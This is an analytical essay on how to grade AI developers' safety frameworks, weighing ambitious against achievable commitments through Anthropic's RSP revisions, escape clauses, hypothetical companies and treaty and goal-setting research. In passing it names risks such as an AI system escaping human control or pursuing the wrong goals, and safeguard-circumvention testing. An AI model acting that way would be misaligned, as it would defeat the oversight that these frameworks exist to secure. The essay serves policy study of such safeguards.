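# Ambitious or achievable: how to grade AI safety commitments that developers may not keep

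## What safety frameworks commit to and how they are graded

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep the catastrophic risks from its models at an acceptable level. These risks include help with building a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and an AI system escaping human control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for "catastrophic" at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary. There is no common standard for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer picks its own.

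Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve by the end of 2025. The frameworks are largely voluntary, and each developer writes its own and can rewrite it. But lawmakers have started to rely on them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

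### If-then commitments

A framework usually centers on conditional promises that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. X is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer names in advance. Y might be a filter on dangerous requests or protection against theft of the model. In the full version that Stelling and colleagues recommend, the developer pairs a measurable risk threshold with a measurable control threshold, and promises to pause development or deployment if the controls fall short.

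This form is attractive because a developer need not pay for heavy protection around a model that can't do much harm. But the developer has to make the promise before anyone knows what Y will cost or, in some cases, whether Y is possible. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged this in the first RSP and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic compares this with what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. If a model crosses the threshold, or if Anthropic cannot show that it is safely below, Anthropic must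 have safeguards that withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. It must also protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic expected the security part alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

The same policy covers what happens if the safeguards are late. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the gap was in security. It would also pause training of any model of equal or greater ability until the security was ready, which is the most demanding commitment in the document.

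Anthropic calls this package of safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Higher levels are stricter, and Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the company's models of 2023. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training a model that needed ASL-3. Since rewriting the RSP in 2026, the company has used the levels only for safeguards it already runs, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains.

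Many promises of this kind come with an escape clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards in stated circumstances. The clause in the first RSP was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A later clause, in a footnote, was much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also publicly state the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this clause made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Stelling and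 colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they worry that this could lower standards across the industry.

An escape clause pulls a grader in two directions, since a promise with an exit is easier to honour and also worth less.

### The 2024 rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, also at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a rubric so that governments, academics and civil society could judge safety frameworks. It has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators.

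| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely is the framework to keep risk acceptable, if the developer follows it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and for failed safeguards? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Commitment difficulty, developer competence, resources committed |
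| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the people who carry it out do their job? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? | Expert review, implementation audits |

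A framework gets a grade on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade: a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study (a survey followed by discussion and a chance to revise one's answers), or an audit by people with access to confidential information. They proposed the rubric without applying it to any real framework.

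The conflict between ambition and realism is a conflict between the first category and the second. A grader judges effectiveness assuming that the developer does everything it promised ("if adhered to", in the rubric's words), so stricter safeguards can only help. By this logic, Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

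Under the feasibility criterion, the grader judges whether the proposed measures are realistic or "overly ambitious". This includes whether the science exists yet, whether it will exist by the time the commitment falls due, and whether anyone else has done it. The science for formally verifying a frontier model doesn't exist yet and nobody has done it, so the same framework that just scored well gets something like an F here. Alaga and colleagues have a decent reason for including the criterion. They want to avoid a developer relying on a safeguard to control its risks and then discovering that it cannot build it. But the difficulty of a commitment often raises one grade and lowers another.

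Alaga and colleagues do not say how to trade off effectiveness against adherence. They list the lack of weights for the criteria among their rubric's limitations and advise against a single overall grade, though a footnote suggests a possible formula that multiplies the three categories together. Equal weights would clearly mislead in one case they give, where a framework gets an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else but would not deserve praise. They do not discuss the opposite and harder case of a framework with top marks for effectiveness and very poor ones for adherence.

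The compliance criterion also leaves out the chance that a company's leadership will change its commitments, a gap that matters more now than it did in 2024. The criterion is about whether the company will comply with its commitments, but its four indicators cover only the responsibilities, incentives, monitoring and oversight of people below the leadership. The revisions indicator, under robustness, gives credit for updating the framework regularly. A developer could therefore comply with every version of its framework, make each version weaker than the last, and still do well on compliance and revisions.

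Graders who work from the text alone have a similar problem, because a strict promise earns full marks until the developer deletes it. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria of their own. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and they track how scores changed when companies weakened their frameworks.

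### Five ways a commitment can end

To do better than that, a grader needs to estimate how likely a developer is to keep a commitment, which means doing what it originally promised once the original condition arrives. The developer's record is the natural evidence, but the grader has to read it carefully because a commitment can end in five different ways.

In the simplest case, the condition is met and the developer does what it committed to do. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which Williams and Freund describe as already in place, are the obvious candidate.

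A conditional commitment may also never take effect because its condition is never met. Version 2.2 of the RSP included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had identified the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, so the requirement did not apply.

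A developer can also relax a commitment by weakening or removing it before its condition is met. Anthropic did this to the written case two weeks after the Opus 4.6 judgment, when the 2026 rewrite changed it from something Anthropic would do into a recommendation for the whole industry. Relaxing a commitment usually breaks none of the developer's own rules. Anthropic's Version 2.2 permitted changes but required the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy to propose them, the board to approve them after consulting an outside trust, and the company to record them in a public change log.

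An escape clause lets a developer depart from a commitment without changing its text. Williams and Freund say Anthropic could have used one in 2026 but chose not to. They think using the clause would have been worse than rewriting the policy, because it would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Finally, a developer may simply breach a commitment, failing to do what it said even though the condition has been met and no exit applies. The breaches developers admit to tend to be small. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then relaxed the same commitment by extending the interval to six months.

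People disagree about when relaxing a commitment counts as breaching it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the policy's rewrite, wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression of a firmer commitment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, holds that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both could be right, since a company can follow its own procedure exactly and still let down people who took the earlier text at face value. The dispute matters less than it seems for estimating how likely a commitment is to be kept, because either way the developer no longer stands behind the safeguard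 it promised to have in place when the threshold is reached.

Commitments that never came into force are the category most likely to mislead. They are no evidence that a developer keeps its promises, because they required no action. A developer that fully meant to comply would have behaved the same as one that meant to back out once it saw what compliance involved. Suppose a company has made ten commitments, of which nine never fell due and one did and was honoured. The company can truthfully say it has broken none of the ten, but only one was tested. If it also deleted three others shortly before they fell due, leaving those out makes its record look even better, since the commitments that survive to their due date will tend to be the ones that are easier to keep.

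A record of no thresholds reached may even count slightly against a developer, because the developer usually decides whether a model has reached one. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's arguments for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, because the consequences would be burdensome. In the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic said that ruling out the researcher threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. That doesn't make the judgment wrong, but it means that the absence of a reported crossing partly reflects the developer's own assessment.

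### Two developers

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have about equally capable models. Alder commits that if one of its models can dramatically speed up AI research, it will protect the weights from theft by a leading state's intelligence service, and will halt training until it can. No one has secured a frontier model that well, and Alder's competitors have promised nothing similar. A well-informed outsider puts the chance that Alder follows through at perhaps one in ten. Birch commits to security against criminals and ordinary corporate spies, so a state could probably still steal its model, and it says nothing about halting training. Most of Birch's measures are already running, and the same outsider puts its chance of following through at nine in ten.

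On the rubric, Alder might get an A for credibility and an E for feasibility, and Birch close to the reverse. These grades describe both companies fairly, but a regulator or an investor couldn't tell from them which company has made the better commitment.

There are four main views on how to grade these commitments. One is that a developer should commit to whatever would make the risk acceptable, so Alder deserves credit now and blame later if it backs out. Another, close to the one Williams and Freund reach about Anthropic, is that a developer should promise only what it can achieve and be honest about the rest, which favours Birch. The third is that each commitment should be graded by its expected effect. That is how much it would reduce risk, discounted by the chance that the developer drops it, plus whatever it changes in the meantime. The fourth is that only commitments outsiders can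 enforce deserve credit, so Alder and Birch both score next to nothing until theirs are enforceable.

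## The case for committing to whatever would make the risk acceptable

People who side with Alder think a developer should base its commitment on the size of the danger, even if nobody knows how to meet it yet. If the developer can't achieve the necessary safeguards, they think it should stop until it can.

Safety frameworks began with this idea. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week after Anthropic's first RSP and explained the reasoning behind such policies. It was published by METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper starts with a possible harm and sets out what a developer must do to prevent it. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If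 the developer couldn't prevent the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent the theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and develop no more models with that ability.

For abilities that could cause human extinction, METR thought the necessary protections were very far from achievable and might need major advances in basic science. A developer might commit to an indefinite pause until those advances came.

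METR did allow a developer facing reckless competitors to carry on if it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves.

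Anthropic encouraged people to read its policy this way. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued that campaigners for an AI pause should treat good RSPs as a necessary first step. But Mowshowitz wrote in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that no developer had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train.

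### The comparison with other dangerous industries

Some critics think developers have never really based their commitments on the danger, because they have never said how much danger they would accept. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks published between late 2023 and early 2025. They wrote it for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose contributors speak only for themselves. They think a developer should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and halt if that risk exceeds the benefits. None of the five frameworks included any provision for assigning probabilities. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

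Persuasion is one example. Anthropic's 2025 policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand this ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving something out, though a well-supported estimate of low risk would. They also note that Anthropic had once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. No other developer had promised this, and Anthropic later removed the promise.

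Others have made similar complaints. Siméon Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling" if a developer cannot rule out a 1% risk of extinction. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared Anthropic's RSP with British government guidance and asked for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, looked for lessons in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

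The comparison shows how little the frameworks promise, but it is a weaker guide to what one company should promise on its own. A nuclear operator meets a strict standard because it can't legally run a plant otherwise, and its competitors face the same law. Engineers also understand reactors well enough to make meaningful failure estimates, whereas an estimate for a frontier model might be little more than a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this but would still rather have the guess made public. Not everyone admires the nuclear example. A commenter on *Responsible nuclear power*, apparently a parody of RSPs, objected that society had harmfully over-regulated nuclear power.

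Collman and colleagues don't expect AI companies to find adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, so a commitment that meets their standard would mean not building the most advanced systems.

### What a strict standard can do if the developer drops it

A strict commitment may be useful even if the developer is likely to abandon it. Lawmakers can't easily work out what it would take to contain a model that speeds up AI research, and developers are better placed to know. If Alder writes that such a model needs protection from a leading state's spies, lawmakers learn something they would not have learned from Birch's policy.

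But Alder could publish the same standard as a recommendation, without promising to meet it. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted recommendations Anthropic could urge governments to enforce if the political will appeared.

A recommendation may even be less misleading than a commitment. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he used to warn people that China would steal the weights of any really powerful model. They would answer that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, so it must be possible. Habryka thinks this belief led them to make serious strategic mistakes. They had treated a statement of what safety required as a forecast of what Anthropic would achieve.

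On the other hand, a company that recommends what it won't do itself is easy to dismiss. Another commenter compared this to a non-vegan preaching veganism, and Karnofsky grants that regulators may regard it as empty talk. A third worried that if no company commits to showing that its risks are low, it will become normal not to show it. So the standard can inform lawmakers even if no company promises to meet it, though it will probably be less persuasive.

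A strict standard also makes a shortfall easier to see. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a dangerous model that a foreign state could steal. Alder has missed its strict published standard and has to explain why, while Birch has fully complied with a weaker one. The public faces the same risk from both, but people can learn of it only from Alder's failure to meet its standard.

This works even if Alder breaks its commitment, but only if Alder admits that its model has crossed the threshold. That condition is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, and Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A developer could yield to that pressure without anyone outside knowing. An honest developer could also miss a crossing, because tests put only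 a lower bound on what a model can do, as Collman and colleagues point out. In either case the gap stays hidden, and the public wrongly believes that a strict standard is protecting it.

There is also a case for writing down strict terms early. METR hoped that conditional commitments would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too soon to worry. The sceptics could agree because they didn't expect the conditions to be met for a long time, if ever. When the danger became clearer, everyone would already have agreed on what to do, and bargaining would start from that agreement. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, hoped that governments would treat the commitments companies had adopted as a minimum for regulation if the political will was strong.

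This has worked only partly. Karnofsky says lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. A commenter replied that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers already contains something close to METR's rule, which is that a developer may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. But the same commenter noted that developers make this determination using the methods in their own safety frameworks. Developers therefore still have a large say in what the rule means.

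Within Anthropic, the written standard did put the burden on those who wanted to loosen it. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. The standard slowed the change but didn't save the pause commitment. For later bargaining to start from a strict standard, that standard probably has to last until someone who can impose it on everyone takes it up.

### A pause as a signal, and the grey zone

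AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while continuing to build it, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt the warnings. A company that stopped training, lost revenue and let its competitors catch up would be harder to doubt. Economists call this a costly signal, because a company would be unlikely to do it unless it believed the danger was real.

Unlike the arguments from information and visibility, this one depends on the developer keeping its commitment. If everyone expects Alder not to pause when the time comes, they learn very little from its commitment to do so.

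Credibility matters even more if the aim is to influence competitors before a race starts. A critic of Anthropic's rewrite compared a pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a first strike helps nobody, but a believable threat to retaliate may prevent the strike. Similarly, a believable promise to stop might have prevented an AI race, even if stopping looks pointless once the race has started. The analogy seems weak, because retaliation hurts the attacker while a pause mostly hurts the company that pauses. Karnofsky thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat one company pausing alone as an opportunity.

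Karnofsky's main reply to the signalling argument is that there is a "grey zone", in which a developer can't make a good enough case that the risk is low but also lacks compelling evidence that it is high. METR's proposal seemed to assume a single line that developers would cross before they had imposed much risk, but late enough that they could show governments the danger and get them to act. Karnofsky now thinks that assumption was a mistake. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

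A strict standard calls for a pause as soon as a developer can't show that its model is safe, but the evidence that would persuade governments may come much later, or never. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in today's politics would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and would probably make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire. It would also give up influence, since the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw.

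This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a pause to work as an alarm, but it doesn't settle the matter. A costly signal is most useful when the public evidence is ambiguous, because clear evidence would make the signal unnecessary. Karnofsky bases his prediction about whether governments would see a pause as sincere or delusional on his own judgment, not on a case in which someone tried it. He also accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think he can specify them well enough to commit in advance. His reply is therefore a stronger argument against pausing automatically at the first sign of uncertainty than against ever pausing alone.

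The grey zone also gives no reason to think that carrying on is safe. Another critic of the rewrite argued that if nobody can measure the risk, no company can know which models will be destructive, and that Anthropic had responded to this problem by removing its red lines. A company that paused would at least stop adding to a danger it couldn't measure, though how much that would help depends on whether its competitors carried on.

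### Why a perfect record may mean little

Research on treaties gives graders a reason to be careful about preferring Birch because it keeps its word. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly mattered.

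They imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't considered that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely work hard to negotiate agreements they expect someone to keep violating.

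To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The baseline can be the situation when they signed or the trend before that. Many well-kept treaties are shallow. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Mediterranean countries removed any meaningful restriction on dumping from their marine pollution plan so that they could agree on it, and pollution increased.

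Birch's commitments are shallow in the same way, because Birch already had most of the measures in place when it promised them. If it honoured every commitment for five years, that would be some evidence that it is well organised and doesn't break its word carelessly, but almost no evidence of what it would do if keeping a promise meant cancelling a major release. A grader can roughly judge a commitment's depth by checking which safeguards the developer already had when it made the commitment, and which ones similar companies use without having promised anything.

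The same research also gives reason to doubt Alder's promise. Downs and colleagues model two states that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and Alder has made a very deep promise that nobody enforces. It is arguably worse off than a state in a treaty, because its competitors don't restrain themselves in return. A grader can therefore discount Birch's perfect record, but that is no reason to trust Alder.

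Downs and colleagues acknowledge some deep agreements without strong enforcement, such as the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the treaties. They also note that new technology or a change in prices can make a demanding agreement easier to keep. Alder's promise would look much more believable if protecting a model from a foreign state became cheap.

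## The case for committing only to what the developer can achieve

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a promise a developer can't keep does harm while it is in force. He has changed his mind since his work with METR, and now thinks a developer should choose public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and that it will still be glad to have chosen when it has to do the work.

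Karnofsky is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and led the rewrite he defends. A commenter on his essay also pointed out that he stands to gain financially through his marriage when the company goes public. But he saw from inside the company how the old policy worked in practice. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive about it.

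### How an unachievable commitment can do harm

The most serious harm from unachievable commitments is to a developer's judgment of its own models. Anthropic could switch on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution because they came at what it calls a reasonable cost to its operations.

The next thresholds were different because people generally took the old policy to mean that models reaching them needed protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without slowing down drastically, possibly for years, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of such models within two years. The kind of uncertain evidence that had led to extra safeguards at the lower threshold could have halted the company at the higher one. When a halt is possible, even honest people will look harder for reasons to conclude that a model hasn't reached the threshold.

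Events later in 2026 fit this account. Under the rewritten policy, reaching the threshold for automated AI research no longer implies a pause. Anthropic must instead pursue the relevant goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that the company does not treat as binding. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model did not itself meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

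A company that declares a threshold early, based on a forecast, does not act as if it fears the consequences. This is only one case, though, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons not to play down a risk. The declaration also has much milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have had, so it may alarm fewer people. Williams and Freund expect that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not get the reaction that a pause would.

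Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Suppose a policy requires two people to approve every use of the model weights, and requests arrive so often that colleagues start approving them without reading them. The company then complies with the rule but is hardly any safer. Karnofsky gives no example of this from Anthropic, so the claim is best read as a prediction.

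Karnofsky gives an example of a rule drawing effort away from other useful work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time available. If the standard didn't require this, Anthropic would probably have met it without the data limits.

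The ASL-4 goal was so remote that it stopped guiding anyone's work. As Karnofsky saw it, Anthropic could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of money, or it could improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work was gone. This is a problem for the argument that strict commitments focus effort, since Anthropic's strictest ones apparently did so the least.

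Karnofsky also fears that a safety policy that imposes large burdens for small benefits could turn people against safety policies in general. He expects that a company that adopted a strict commitment for show would drop it once it became burdensome, and that most onlookers would think the commitment had been unreasonable. That is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it, and the loudest critics of Anthropic's rewrite complained that the company had given up too much.

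### Risk reduction for each unit of cost

Karnofsky generally aims to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but thinks a policy that takes them into account will reduce risk more in the end.

Suppose a company will accept up to 100 units of cost for safety before it abandons its policy. A long pause would cut the risk by 30% and cost 150. Five smaller measures would each cut the risk by about 4% and cost 15. If the company commits to the pause, it will eventually drop the commitment and may not reduce the risk at all. If it commits to the five measures, it cuts the risk by about a fifth at a total cost of 75, which is within its limit.

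But outsiders don't know the limit of what a company can achieve, and the company has an incentive to understate it. A commitment may also raise that limit. Karnofsky himself believes the old policy got Anthropic to make its models harder to misuse than it otherwise would have. And a ratio is a poor guide to how much a company should do in total, because the company could get an excellent ratio from one cheap filter and stop there.

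The example also assumes that small improvements add up. Karnofsky rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless humanity adopts dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for. Someone who holds that view will see little value in the five measures, because they would barely reduce the chance of disaster. Two people could therefore agree completely about how companies behave and still disagree about Alder and Birch.

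### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion to Karnofsky's by comparing the options Anthropic had. It could have kept its pause commitment and paused when its safeguards fell short. Competitors would then have pulled ahead, which Anthropic believes would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. The third option was to drop the commitment openly, explain why and introduce other measures. Williams and Freund prefer this option because they think honesty about real constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

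They do think that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. But they worry less about this than other critics do, because they already doubted that it would pause. They also give Anthropic credit for keeping its existing protections and for promising regular Risk Reports, in which it will explain its decisions and cover some models that it uses only internally. Anthropic has also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and the cost is similar.

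Karnofsky considered having Anthropic write the new policy but hold it back until the company needed the escape clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans. He also thought a last-minute switch would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

Anthropic could have taken a less honest approach and defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Graders should watch for this approach elsewhere, since a developer that makes a vague commitment and later defines it in an easy way will appear to have kept its word.

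The three options also leave out shorter or narrower pauses. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading company would pause or slow development significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. He may still be right, because a pause in general release is not a pause in development, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, presents its recent steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But a developer that can hold back releases without having committed to it could probably promise to do so in some circumstances.

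### What stops a developer from choosing easy goals?

Little in the policy itself stops Anthropic from setting easy goals. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and so is "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz thinks even the goals Anthropic calls ambitious "don't seem ambitious".

Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic chose its Roadmap goals, it asked, among other things, who would have to be involved and whether they thought the goal was doable. It also asked in what circumstances the company might regret the commitment because the effort would have been better spent elsewhere. These are sensible questions, designed to catch goals that are too hard or that would take effort away from better uses, but they would not catch a goal that is too easy.

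Karnofsky relies mostly on employees who care about safety to push for good goals, and on outsiders to compare what different companies publish. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it couldn't achieve it. Karnofsky admits that a company could use its freedom to do nothing instead of the right thing, and that the pressure on other companies will depend on how worried people are about AI.

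Anthropic's first goals varied in difficulty, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) helps a grader by giving the company's confidence in each. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on how long it keeps customer data. It also noted that its existing practice was already fairly close to its goal for checking how Claude behaves. A harder goal was to build a method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal and described it as a research problem. It has since met that goal early, but it has postponed one goal and retired another.

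Anthropic's decision to leave out some commitments that it could easily have kept is harder to explain. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability, and they think these would burden the company relatively little. The argument against unachievable commitments doesn't justify leaving them out. A grader who accepts that argument should therefore still mark a developer down for promising much less than it could achieve.

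By that test Birch, which mostly promised what it was already doing, doesn't do very well either.

### Personal records and world records

Karnofsky grants that people may feel less pressure to meet a goal when failure no longer threatens a pause. But he expects more specific and realistic goals to make up for this, just as he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record.

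*Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) summarises 35 years of psychological research. It reports that people with specific, difficult goals consistently outperform people who are trying to do their best. Performance rises as goals get harder, until people reach the limits of their ability or lose their commitment to the goal. It then levels off or falls. People are more committed to a goal when they have announced it publicly and when they believe they can reach it.

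These findings support Karnofsky up to a point. A world record is far beyond an ordinary runner, so setting it as a goal gains nothing and may lead the runner to give up. Replacing the vague demands of ASL-4 with specific public goals also fits the findings well. But the same findings favour goals near the limit of what people can do, and people often miss those. The people who get the most done tend to have the hardest goals and to be the least satisfied with their results. A developer that meets every goal on its list has probably set them too low, and a grader who only counts the goals met will encourage developers to set low goals.

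Difficult goals help less with complex tasks. When people don't yet know how to do something, a demanding target can even make them do worse than if they had tried their best. A goal about learning, such as finding several possible methods, then works better. Protecting a model from a leading state is probably such a task. One Roadmap goal was to list the components that extreme security would require and to estimate the cost and time. That seems a sensible first step, though it is far easier than providing the security.

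People who miss a goal can also be tempted to cheat. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had people make words from a set of letters and check their own work. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those who had only tried to do their best, especially if they had missed the goal narrowly. This fits Karnofsky's fear about developers judging their own thresholds. It is also a reason to worry about a company that grades its own Roadmap.

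Most of this research is about individuals and small groups, so it can only suggest how a large company will behave. Another weakness of the running analogy is that any faster time counts as an improvement. A runner who needs to catch a train gains nothing from a personal record if they still reach the station a minute late.

### Could outsiders judge the thresholds instead?

If pressure distorts a developer's judgment, the developer could keep the strict commitment and let someone else decide. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that the pressure he described should cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that the company had responded by committing to even less. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, such as the pressure not to admit a mistake, rather than pressure from executives. That doesn't really answer the objection, since an outside assessor would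 help with psychological pressure too.

He did have reasons to be careful about outside review. A reviewer who has seen secret information can criticise the company in public, and the company can't easily reply without revealing the secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many of Anthropic's employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to organisations that might do the reviews. So the February policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances, at a very high level of capability, although Anthropic was already running pilots.

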